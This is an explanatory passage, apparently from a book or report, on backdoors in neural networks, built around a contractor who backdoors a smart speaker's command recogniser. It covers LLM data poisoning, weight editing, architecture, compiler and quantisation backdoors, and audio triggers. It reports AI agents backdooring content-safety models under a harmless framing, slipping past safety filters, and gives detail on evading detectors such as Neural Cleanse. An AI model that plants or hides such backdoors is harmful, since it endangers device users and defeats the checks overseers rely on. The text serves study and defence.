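In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that for language models the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Researchers had long described poisoning by that share, which suggested that a large dataset offers some protection. The team trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to plant a trigger phrase that would make a model write gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

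The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made almost no difference to the attack. One plausible reason is that clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. However, continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

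Later work confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but 250 is not always enough. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model to send a user's passwords to an attacker once the computer's date reached 2026. The researchers varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately over 161 training runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however few clean ones there were, and success became common only from about 1,000.

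They also found that once the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model often leaked passwords on ordinary dates as well. Of the 36 successful backdoors trained with at least as much clean data as poison, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. With more poison than clean data, only 7 of 27 misfired that rarely. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, because the contractor has a hundred clean recordings for each poisoned one.

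Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a more complicated payload needs many more poisoned documents. With 2,500 of them, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the largest agent ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of test requests, even counting requests where it did so in just one of 32 attempts. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run with a rare string as the trigger.

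Getting 250 documents into a training set is much harder for an outsider than for a supplier. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of entering a language model's training data. At that rate, an outside attacker would need to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments in, while the contractor in the example can add 250 recordings in an afternoon.

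A command recogniser is thousands of times smaller than these language models and learns a much narrower task, so the numbers do not apply to it directly. If 250 recordings were enough, the poisoning rate would be 0.25%. If the contractor needed 40 times as many, the rate would be about 10%, similar to what Gu and colleagues used on digits, and nothing in the arrangement prevents the contractor from poisoning that many.

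### Why the acceptance test misses the backdoor

A secret sound that occurs naturally in one recording in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of turning up in the device maker's 10,000 recordings. If it occurs in only one recording in a million, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the device maker would need about three million recordings. At a second each, that is 832 hours of audio, all of which somebody has to collect and label. The attacker can defeat even this effort by choosing a sound that occurs once in a billion recordings.

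The real chance may be lower than 1%, because the calculation treats the recordings as independent samples of what a speaker will hear in people's homes. A device maker that records volunteers in a quiet room gets 10,000 samples of roughly the same background, and a sound that is merely uncommon in kitchens may never occur in that room.

Even if the test happened to include the trigger sound, that would add just one wrong answer to a test that allows 500, and nobody would investigate it unless they already suspected the sound.

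An honest contractor with poisoned data would have little warning either. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples, varying only the random starting point. The final losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The device maker can learn a little more from the test by checking which wrong answers the model gives. Liu and colleagues noticed that their backdoored face recogniser's errors were concentrated on the attacker's chosen person, whereas the original's were spread almost evenly. In the example, 150 false reports of "unlock" instead of the 40 or so expected from ordinary mistakes would justify a closer look. The check needs no extra testing, but the contractor can run it too and retrain the model before delivery if the errors look suspicious.

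## Inserting a backdoor by editing weights, architecture or the compiled model

A contractor who delivers a finished model can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data, by training a normal model and then changing some of its weights directly. An auditor who listened to all 100,000 training recordings would find nothing wrong with them.

### Setting weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that editing weights by hand can plant a backdoor in ordinary image classifiers. Their method relies on the fact that neurons can compute logical rules. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs zero if the result is negative. A neuron with two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, computes "and" if both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, because its output, max(0, a + b − 1), is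 1 only when both inputs are 1. Other weights and biases give "or" and "not". With enough such neurons, an attacker can write a rule like "if the sound is present, answer 'unlock'" into a network without any training.

Some neurons in a trained network respond to arbitrary patterns mostly unrelated to the task, and these neurons have little effect on the later layers. Hong and colleagues make a few of them respond strongly to the trigger and connect them to the attacker's chosen output. The altered neurons barely activate on clean inputs, so the network's ordinary outputs change little.

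The researchers tried this on four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces) and four architectures. Every backdoored model had an attack success rate of at least 96% and lost at most about three percentage points of clean accuracy. Inserting the backdoor took a few minutes for the simpler networks and an hour for the face recogniser. The researchers needed no training data, only 50 to 250 similar examples to see how the neurons responded. On the small photographs, 50 examples were enough for a 100% attack success rate, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well.

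Many defences missed these backdoors because their designers had assumed that the attacker would poison the data. The attacker edits the model after training, so it doesn't help to search the training set for suspicious examples or to use a training method that limits the influence of unusual ones. Some methods for inspecting finished models were also designed for small triggers that work nearly every time. Neural Cleanse, one well-known method, detected only 10% of backdoored digit recognisers when the trigger was a larger square of 12 by 12 pixels. It detected none when the researchers used a smaller square and let the attack success rate drop to 93%. However, the researchers knew which defence they had to evade, and an attacker who didn't know might be less successful.

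Evidence on whether fine-tuning removes a handmade backdoor is mixed. Fine-tuning barely changes the weights of a neuron that is inactive on every clean example, and Hong and colleagues exploited this. Five passes through clean data cut their attack success rate by about 11% at most, compared with up to 16% for backdoors planted by poisoning. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reported that handmade backdoors disappeared after a single pass. Its model was trained on German road signs and retrained on Belgian ones, while Hong and colleagues kept the same task, which may explain part of the difference. A device maker therefore can't rely on brief retraining to remove such a backdoor.

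### AI agents that edit weights

Setting weights by hand takes an expert, but in November 2026 three papers showed that AI can do much of that expert's work. Around the same time, Takehi and colleagues published work on "weight-space programming", in which a language model reads another network's weights and changes them to meet a request in plain English. They used it harmlessly, to improve a small model's mathematics.

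*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method for planting a backdoor in an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. Lazarus repurposes dormant neurons, which the researchers define as neurons whose removal hardly changes the model's ordinary predictions. It uses about one neuron for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the attacker's command. Fewer than ten neurons are enough for a short command that downloads and runs a longer program. Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions, mainly that the model represents triggered and ordinary text differently enough for a simple test to separate them.

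In an agent model with 8 billion weights, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 examples, was enough to plant a backdoor. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the trigger-free ones. A model with 27 billion weights was harder to backdoor. Editing six of its neurons gave an attack success rate of 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. Two edited versions of the larger model each completed 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each task was attempted only once, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

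The success rates come from checking what the model would write next in recorded sessions, so they don't measure how often an agent acting freely would carry out the whole attack. An attacker also needs write access to the stored weights, which might come from a stolen account or a break-in at a storage system. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft, where Zeng and colleagues work, had not seen attackers use the technique.

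Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026, when it discovered that dormant neurons could be edited and chained together in this way. The researchers then spent months formalising and testing the idea. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) left the whole job to agents. They asked two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to backdoor five models that process both images and text. The agents could run each target model and measure the results, but were not allowed to train it. They also designed the trigger, a change to the image too faint for a person to notice.

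Three of the targets screen images for unsafe content. After the edits, they rated 93% to 100% of triggered unsafe images as safe, while their scores on ordinary images changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two targets read text in images, and the trigger made them give the attacker's answer 78% to 100% of the time. The agents changed less than 0.03% of each model's weights, and every run cost under $30. The runs on the image-screening models took between one and two and a half hours. The researchers had presented the task to the agents as harmless weight editing, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the eight runs.

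In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) set stricter conditions. They gave five language models a target model's weights and a description of the desired backdoor, but no examples from the task. The language models could not run the target or compute gradients, the measurements a training program uses to adjust each weight. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets.

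| Target | Editors that succeeded | Weights Astra changed | Clean accuracy before Astra's edit | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 5 of 5 | 6 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Larger network for small photographs | 4 of 5 | 83,407 (0.75%) | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Language model sorting news by topic | 1 of 5 | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.8% | 94.5% |

All the successful edits had an attack success rate of 100%. In the digit network, Astra needed to change only six of about 235,000 weights, and the rate of false activations stayed as low as before. In the photograph network, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights than Astra, but an acceptance test would catch its edit, because clean accuracy fell to 69.5% and the network gave the attacker's answer for 24.4% of ordinary pictures of other things. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of failed attempts, so their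 results show that such edits are possible but not how often a request succeeds.

These tools change little for the dishonest contractor in the example, who can already poison the data at almost no cost. They matter more for a junior employee or an intruder who can overwrite the finished model but doesn't know how to backdoor it. Such a person may now need only $30 and a written request. Safety filters are a weak barrier, especially since an attacker can run some capable models with public weights without a provider's filters.

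None of the three November papers tested a speech model. A command recogniser is closer in size and task to the digit and photograph networks than to a large language model, so an AI could probably edit one. It is less clear whether the backdoor would respond reliably to a sound played across a room.

### Backdoors in the architecture

The device maker in the example chose the architecture, but many buyers leave that choice to the contractor, and many contractors copy the code that defines the architecture from a public project. Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in that code.

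An added connection carries the original image directly to a late layer of the network. A fixed calculation on this connection produces numbers close to zero for ordinary images but very large ones for an image that contains a small checkerboard. These large numbers overwhelm the signals from the rest of the network. The calculation has no adjustable weights, so training cannot remove it.

A network with this architecture classified 80.2% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 81.4% for an unmodified one. With the checkerboard present, it scored 10.0%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. The researchers then discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. The retrained network labelled every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith. Backdoors planted by poisoning or by hand did not survive retraining, because they were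 in the discarded weights. A device maker could therefore train a model entirely on its own trusted recordings and still have a backdoor, if it copied someone else's architecture.

The attacker in this experiment couldn't choose the model's answer. It depended on weights from training that the attacker did not control, so "Will Smith" was an accident. A smart speaker with this kind of backdoor might answer "unlock" by chance, but would more likely give some other wrong command. A contractor who supplies both the architecture and the weights has more control and can add a separate network to detect the trigger. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to earlier work by Tang and colleagues.

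An architectural backdoor is also easier to see than one in the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design with a direct connection from input to output and looking for other unusual components. Such inspection is harder if a program designed the architecture, since those designs are often irregular. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* notes that no mainstream benchmark contains detailed labels for malicious structures, which makes it hard to judge how well automated checks would find them.

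### Backdoors added by the compiler

The compiler, which turns the model into a program for the chip, can add a backdoor even if the data, architecture and weights have not been tampered with. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used compiler, to do this. The resulting program checks each input for the trigger and gives the attacker's answer if the trigger is present.

The attack had a 100% success rate on images and text and did not change the output on any clean input. Even a device maker that had the untampered original could compare it with the compiled model on its 10,000 recordings and see no difference due to the backdoor.

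Guessing the trigger is also impractical. In one demonstration, a text classifier labelled a violent passage harmless because of the spacing of the word "and". Someone who knew that the trigger was a pattern of this kind would still have about 4 million (2²²) possibilities to try, and the chosen pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The image trigger has about 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, too many to search.

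Clifford and colleagues describe three ways such a backdoor could reach a product. The device maker might download a model that someone else has compiled, or use a compiler whose code it has not checked. An attacker might also contribute code to a trusted compiler, for example to support a new chip. The last possibility is a particular concern for connected devices, which use many kinds of specialised chip. Attackers have slipped a malicious component into PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, though that was ordinary malicious code and not a backdoor in a model.

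Retraining the model doesn't remove the backdoor if the device maker compiles the new version with the same compiler. Someone has to find the backdoor in the compiled program itself, which Clifford and colleagues consider a significant challenge without a trustworthy record of how that program was made. They did not test speech models, but the attack is not limited in principle to images and text.

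### Backdoors that appear after rounding

Engineers often shrink a model for a small chip by rounding its weights, a process called quantisation. In the common form that *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) describes, the converter divides each weight by a step size s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. With b bits per weight, the step size is

s = largest weight (ignoring its sign) / (2^(b−1) − 1).

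Eight bits allow 256 different values and four bits only 16. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step size at four bits is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3.

Two weights are enough to show how rounding can activate a backdoor. Suppose someone says "stop", and the model scores "stop" 0.5 higher than "unlock". Two weights feed the "unlock" score, and the secret sound sends a signal of 10 through each. Without the sound, both signals are 0.

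| Version | First weight | Second weight | Added to "unlock" by the sound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.26 | −0.24 | 2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2 | "stop" |
| Four bits | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 | "unlock" |

Each weight changed by only 0.04, but both changes pushed the score in the same direction. When the sound is absent, these weights add nothing to the score in either version, so the changes don't affect accuracy on clean inputs.

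At eight bits, the step size is about 0.0055 and rounding moves no weight by more than 0.0028, but a real network has many thousands of weights. If 1,000 of them each carry a signal of 1 and shift by 0.002 in the same direction, the score changes by 2. These small errors mostly cancel in an honestly trained model, but an attacker can train the model so that they add up when the trigger is present. The attacker does this by rewarding the payload in the rounded version and penalising it in the full-precision version.

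*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reports that backdoors of this kind in image classifiers had an attack success rate of 9% to 29% at full precision and 96% to 100% after rounding to four bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) found a similar effect at eight bits, where more than 90% of triggered images produced the payload.

The attacker doesn't have to interfere with the conversion. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a model that showed no backdoor at full precision but acquired a highly effective one after the standard eight-bit conversion in TensorFlow Lite, a common tool for putting models on small devices. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed about the same. In the smart speaker example, the contractor could deliver a full-precision recogniser that ignores the secret sound, and the device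 maker's engineers would activate the backdoor when they converted the model with a tool nobody had tampered with.

Whoever converts the model can also plant a backdoor in it, even if it had none before. The converter can choose, within limits, whether to round a weight up or down, and *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) uses that choice to create a backdoor while preserving accuracy on clean inputs. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that rounding can also make a language model behave harmfully without any trigger in the input.

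Rounding sometimes damages a backdoor instead. When Dabholkar and colleagues converted their edited models to four and eight bits, some of the backdoors survived. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working properly, but the model also began giving wrong or garbled answers to ordinary inputs. The unedited models still worked after the same conversion. A purchased model that unexpectedly fails when the device maker compresses it is therefore worth checking for a backdoor, although a careful attacker would test the conversion before delivery.

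The device maker should search for backdoors in the compressed, compiled version that customers will receive, as well as repeating the accuracy test on it. If the same recogniser ships on two different chips, the device maker has two versions to check. It should also keep and examine the full-precision model, because quantisation can make some detection methods less effective, and a scan of the compressed model alone could miss a backdoor. *Quantization Blindspots* investigates this problem.

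## Sounds that work as triggers for a command recogniser

In the example so far, the secret sound has only had to work in a computer file. In a customer's home, it has to be played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone across the room. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each change the sound, so a trigger that works almost every time in a file can fail in a kitchen.

The trigger also has to be less noticeable than the command it replaces. Many smart speakers accept commands from any voice once they are activated, so an attacker who can play sounds in the room could play the word "unlock" instead. A secret sound helps the attacker only if people nearby ignore it or can't hear it.

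### From loudspeaker to spectrogram

A cheap loudspeaker reproduces very low and very high notes weakly, so it alters the trigger from the start. The sound then fades with distance, bounces off walls and furniture, and mixes with other noise. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, describe this with a standard formula. If s is the sound that leaves the loudspeaker and n is the background noise, the microphone receives

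r(t) = Σₖ h(k) · s(t − k) + n(t),

where h(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives after a delay of k time steps. Together, the values of h form the room impulse response, which is roughly what a microphone would record after one sharp clap. Echoes in a living room take a few tenths of a second to die away, so a 20-millisecond click reaches the microphone as a much longer smear.

The device then measures the microphone's signal, typically 16,000 times a second for speech. Software converts the measurements into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and often condenses it further. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept 13 numbers for every 32 milliseconds, which reduced a one-second recording from 16,000 measurements to about 400 numbers. A trigger can work only if it changes those numbers.

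Timing is also difficult, because the attacker doesn't know when somebody will speak. A half-second trigger can start at 8,001 different points in a one-second recording. When Lan and colleagues used a whistle that always came at the same point in the training recordings, it worked 36.2% of the time. Varying its position during training raised this to 56.7%. An attacker can also play the trigger in a loop, so that some of it overlaps whatever the person says.

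A trigger should not be so loud that it drowns out the speech. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), which deals with large speech models, rules out such sounds. Loud music would also confuse a recogniser without a backdoor, so an error made while it is playing is weak evidence of a backdoor.

### Ultrasound

An inaudible sound is the obvious choice for a secret trigger. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing.

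However, a digital recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, because it needs more than two measurements per cycle. A recording sampled at 16 kHz therefore holds nothing above 8 kHz. A well-designed device filters out higher frequencies before it samples the sound. Without that filter, the 21 kHz tone would appear in the recording as a false tone at 5 kHz (21 minus 16), which is not the trigger the model learned.

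Koffas and colleagues avoided the limit by converting Warden's recordings of single words from 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz, a rate high enough to include the tone. They added the tone to a few training recordings and changed those recordings' labels. With the two convolutional networks they tested, 80 poisoned recordings or fewer were enough for a high attack success rate, and the best triggers came close to 100%. Eighty recordings were 0.59% of the training data for a ten-word recogniser and 0.21% for a thirty-word one. A third network, of a different type, needed more. Longer tones worked better, and five short bursts spread over the one-second recording usually worked better than one burst of the same total length.

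The conversion probably made the attack look easier than it would be in a product. Raising a file's sampling rate does not restore sounds that the original recording missed, so the clean recordings were empty above 8 kHz. The tone was the only sound in that band, much like the bright pixels that Gu and colleagues placed in a dark corner of their digit images. Recordings made at 44.1 kHz would contain some sound there, such as jangling keys, and the model would have to learn to tell it from the trigger.

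The team also put a backdoored model into an Android app and played the tone near a phone. The tone was too faint to compete with speech, so the backdoor worked reliably only in silence. A laptop's loudspeaker had to be right beside the phone, but with cheap home cinema speakers the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time at up to a metre.

To use the 21 kHz tone as a trigger, an attacker needs to be close to the device with a loudspeaker that can play the tone strongly, and the device must sample at more than 42 kHz. People in the room would probably notice nothing, although Koffas and colleagues heard a faint click at the start when they played a poisoned recording very loudly. A device maker can block the tone by filtering the input properly and sampling at 16 kHz, which most speech systems do anyway.

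### Short everyday sounds

A trigger can also be an audible sound that nobody finds suspicious. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes triggers made by Shi and colleagues (2022) that last less than a second and resemble birdsong or footsteps. These triggers had a high success rate on both command and speaker recognition.

Shi's team adjusted the sound and the model together during training. They placed the sound at a random point in each recording, so the model learned to respond wherever the sound occurred. Lan and colleagues point out that this method requires control of both the model and the whole training set. The contractor in the example has that control, but someone who only sells recordings does not.

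Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a 200-millisecond trigger and played the resulting audio across real rooms. The attack success rate ranged from 35% to 98% across six models, three for commands and three for speaker recognition. This range suggests that a trigger that works well on one model may not work as well on another.

To set off the backdoor, the attacker needs only an ordinary loudspeaker within earshot of the device, such as a phone in a visitor's pocket or a television playing an online video. Everybody in the room can hear the sound, but they may not find it suspicious. In Chen and colleagues' listening test, 30 volunteers identified about 74% of the recordings that contained this trigger. The volunteers had just heard examples and knew that some recordings were poisoned, so a family cooking dinner would probably notice far fewer.

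A natural sound is easier to notice for someone checking the training data, because it recurs. Lan and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge whether recordings were clean, and some of the recordings contained the whistle. The volunteers called the whistle recordings clean less than 20% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the clean recordings.

### Faint sounds from ordinary loudspeakers

An attacker can also play a trigger too quietly for people to notice, using frequencies that every loudspeaker and speech system handles. Lan and colleagues used a substitute model to design a half-second noise that worked at any position. They mixed it into recordings of the target word at 30 decibels below the speech, or a thousandth of its power. They left the labels correct, which made this clean-label poisoning. In most tests they altered 70% of the target word's recordings, but the attack success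 rate in files stayed above 80% even when they altered far fewer.

In audio files, the noise worked as a trigger 99.8% of the time. When a phone played it along with recorded commands to a laptop a metre away, it worked 82.7% of the time in a quiet laboratory and 63.6% in a restaurant. Six people also spoke commands in the laboratory while the phone played the noise, and the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for each of them.

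Bystanders might well have heard the noise in the live test. By default, the researchers played every sound, including the trigger, at 55 decibels, about the level of normal conversation. In their listening test, volunteers called 68% of the poisoned recordings clean, but the noise in those recordings was far quieter than the speech. The two results therefore don't show that one trigger was both hard to notice and reliable with live speakers.

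Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, set a stricter limit on loudness. They treated the spectrogram as a picture, measured which fine patterns most affected a model's answers, and built a trigger from them. The trigger lies between 0 and 8 kHz, so it is within the sampling limit, and its energy is below the background noise. An ordinary loudspeaker can repeat it continuously while people talk.

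Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates above 98.2% in files and 81.0% over the air. The over-the-air figure comes from playing recordings that already contained the trigger, so speech and trigger came from the same loudspeaker in fixed proportions. When three people spoke live while a loudspeaker played the trigger, the rate was 65.5% to 72% if the attacker had only poisoned the data, and 73% to 76% if the attacker had controlled the training, as the contractor does.

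Much of that success came from simulating room echoes during training. In one office, at a distance of a metre, the simulation raised the success rate of data poisoning on pre-mixed recordings from 43% to 87.5%. The contractor doesn't need access to customers' homes, because simulating rooms of many sizes is enough.

The recogniser in these over-the-air tests was weak. Even without a backdoor, it got only about 74% of Warden's words right when tested on audio files, so the device maker in the example would have rejected it. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a model with 91.7% accuracy, but they tested that attack only on audio files.

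In the researchers' measurements, the trigger had at most about 44% of the power of the background noise, which is good evidence that people would miss it in an office with the air conditioning on. In a quiet bedroom at night, the attacker would have to play it even more softly to go unnoticed. If the attacker stood outside, the front door would weaken the sound. The tests covered distances of only one or two metres within the same room.

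Zhang and colleagues suggest adding ultrasound to the design in future. A microphone can turn a modulated ultrasonic wave into audible-range sound, which would get around the sampling limit. But an attacker with that equipment could send the word "unlock" the same way and would hardly need the backdoor.

### The echo of a room

TrojanRoom, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses a room's echo as the trigger instead of treating it as a problem. The attacker speaks in a chosen room and needs no loudspeaker, because the walls add the echo to the attacker's voice.

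Everybody else in the room produces the same echo, so the backdoor needs a second condition. For a command recogniser, that condition is a particular word that isn't one of the normal commands. The model gives the attacker's answer only when the input contains both that word and that echo, and ordinary commands still work.

The attacker has to know roughly what the echo will be before training the model. Chen and colleagues estimate how long it lasts from the size of the room and the materials of its surfaces, using a standard formula:

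reverberation time = 24 · ln(10) · V / (−c · S · ln(1 − α)).

V is the volume of the room, S its surface area, c the speed of sound and α the average share of sound that the surfaces absorb. One of the researchers' test rooms measures 6.80 by 5.85 by 2.70 metres. If its surfaces absorbed 10% of the sound, the echo would take about 1.1 seconds to fall to a millionth of its energy. At 30% absorption, which carpets and curtains might provide, it would take 0.33 seconds. The researchers feed the estimated echo time and the positions of the attacker and microphone into a generator that produces artificial room echoes for the training data.

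The researchers poisoned 10% of the training set and found that the attack on the command recogniser needed at least 6% to work well. Across five rooms and three command recognisers, the average attack success rate was between 92.9% and 98.5%, with recorded speech played 1.5 metres from the microphone. The abstract gives a success rate of more than 92% "at a distance of over 5m", but the distance comes from a separate test of 41 positions in one room, where the rate varied from 63.4% to 97.8%. The rate was above 92% at 26 positions and lowest close to the microphone, where the echo is weak compared with the voice.

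When five people spoke live, the average success rate on commands ranged from 43% to 95%, depending on the person and the recogniser. Moving the desks and chairs reduced it sharply, and a backdoor built for one room worked much less often in other rooms, even ones of similar size and materials.

If the trigger is a room echo, people present would hear only a person talking. In a listening test, volunteers picked out only about 22% of the recordings with the echo, compared with 77% of those with a plain tone. They also flagged 50% of the recordings with ultrasound, but that may reflect guessing more than hearing, since ultrasound is above the range of human hearing.

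The room echo suits an attack on one known place, such as a meeting room with a voice-controlled system. It is a poor trigger for the smart lock in the example, because the contractor would have to know in advance how the customer's living room echoes, and a burglar who can speak in that room is already inside the house.

### Changing the voice instead of adding a sound

Every trigger so far except the room echo is a sound added to the speech. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) distinguishes these from triggers that change a component of the speech, such as its pitch, timbre or rhythm. Timbre is the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch.

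Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, extended their earlier pitch trigger and added one based on timbre. For the pitch trigger, they raised the pitch of the whole recording and inserted a very short high note at its loudest point, where the speech helps to hide it. Raising pitch by n semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(n/12), so five semitones would take a voice at 200 Hz to about 267 Hz. For the timbre trigger, they used a voice-conversion program to make the recordings sound as if a chosen person had spoken them.

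Yao and colleagues' rhythm trigger changes the speed of the syllables. Their program repeats some slices of the spectrogram to stretch the speech, or merges neighbouring slices to squeeze it. Another neural network turns the altered spectrogram back into sound. The program then fills any gap with silence to keep the recording at its original length. The words, the pitch and the apparent speaker stay the same.

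These triggers are hard to spot in a dataset with thousands of speakers, because some people naturally have high voices or talk slowly. They are harder to use in a home, because the attacker has to process the speech before the microphone picks it up, which in practice means playing a prepared recording. Lan and colleagues note that this makes most such triggers unsuitable for altering what a customer says live. A recorded voice from outside the window would also attract more attention than a faint hiss. The exception is a trigger based on a real person's voice, which that person can use by speaking. Researchers have also tried voice-based triggers of this kind on large speech models.

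Natural variation in speech hides these triggers, but it also makes accidental activation more likely. Cai and colleagues warn that similar voices can cause false activation in a model with several timbre triggers, so they select voices that are as different as possible. A customer who sounds like the chosen voice could set off the backdoor with every command. The risk is less clear for rhythm. If only the poisoned recordings pass through the network that rebuilds the sound, the model may learn the faint traces that network leaves instead of the rhythm, and a slow talker would then not set off the backdoor.

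### Triggers for speaker recognition

A device maker might have the device check who is speaking before it opens a door, but the model that does the checking can have a backdoor too. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), different clicks make a model identify the speaker as different people, so an attacker could choose the click that makes it identify the speaker as the owner of the house. The clicks carried between half and twice the energy of the speech, so anybody nearby would hear them. The researchers added them only to audio files.

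The room echo worked better against speaker recognition than against command recognition. Chen and colleagues report average success of 97.4% to 100% over the air, and 86% to 100% when their volunteers spoke live. They suggest that the speaker-recognition models were more powerful and so learned the backdoor better. *GDBack* (2026) uses a subtler change for the same task, delaying some frequencies slightly more than others without changing their strength.

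### What survives the journey

The table compares the command-recognition results. The figures come from different models, rooms and distances, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Trigger | In files | Played over the air | With people speaking live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 kHz tone (Koffas and colleagues) | Up to 100% | Above 80% within 1 m, in silence | Too faint to work reliably |
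| Designed noise (Lan and colleagues) | 99.8% | 82.7% in a laboratory, 63.6% in a restaurant | Above 79%, in a laboratory |
| Faint spectrogram pattern (Zhang and colleagues) | Above 98.2% | 80.5% to 93% | 65.5% to 76% |
| Room echo (Chen and colleagues) | – | 92.9% to 98.5% at 1.5 m | 43% to 95% |

A success rate near 100% in audio files is therefore weak evidence of how well a trigger will work on a speaker in a home. For the two faint sounds, the success rate fell by roughly 5 to 35 percentage points when they were played over the air. The lower rate may still be enough for a burglar, since a trigger that works two times in three will probably work within a few attempts. But each attempt requires somebody to wake the speaker again and leaves another entry in its log.

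Noise also makes the recogniser less accurate on commands without the trigger. In Lan and colleagues' tests, its accuracy on these commands was 97.2% for audio files, 94.8% in the laboratory and 72.7% in the restaurant. A customer whose speaker misrecognises more than a quarter of commands is unlikely to think one wrong "unlock" is unusual.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small sets of isolated words. Lan and colleagues list four earlier attacks, including those of Koffas and Shi, and all four used Warden's dataset. Lan's team added Persian football terms, and Zhang's added spoken digits. Each recording in these collections holds a single word or short phrase and lasts about a second, whereas a customer might mumble "unlock the door" while a dishwasher is running.

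The four teams in the table also recorded with laptops, a phone and separate microphones rather than a commercial smart speaker. Smart speakers often combine several microphones and suppress background noise, which might remove a faint trigger. The contractor could allow for this by training on sound that had passed through the real product, if the device maker supplied one.

### The cost of accidental firing

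A wake-word detector listens all day, so even very rare false activations add up. A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. If its backdoor responded by accident to one in a million of them, a single speaker would misfire about every 12 days, and a million speakers would together misfire 86,400 times a day.

| False activation rate per decision | One speaker | A million speakers |
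|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 9 times a day | 8.6 million times a day |
| 1 in a million | Every 12 days | 86,400 times a day |
| 1 in 100 million | Every 3 years | 864 times a day |
| 1 in 86.4 billion | Every 2,700 years | Once a day |

The command recogniser in the example is far less exposed, because it runs only after the wake word and handles perhaps 20 commands a day.

Ordinary test sets are far too small to measure such rates. Lan and colleagues kept back about 7,100 recordings of the ten words for testing. Even if none had set off the backdoor, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 7,100 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an always-on detector would misfire 36 times a day in every home. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the contractor would need about three million decisions without a misfire, or 35 days of continuous sound from typical homes.

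This is a serious problem for triggers based on natural sounds. Suppose a speaker near a garden window hears birds for ten minutes a day and makes 600 decisions in that time. If a birdsong trigger responded to 1% of them, the detector would misfire six times a day in that home, and customers would complain long before a burglar used the backdoor.

Lan and colleagues describe an attack that relies on this kind of accident. The attacker chooses a trigger sound that is likely to occur near the device, so nobody has to play it. However, the attacker can't control when the payload appears and may wait a long time for it. The attack could suit a saboteur who wants a product to fail at random, but not a burglar who needs a door to open at a set time.

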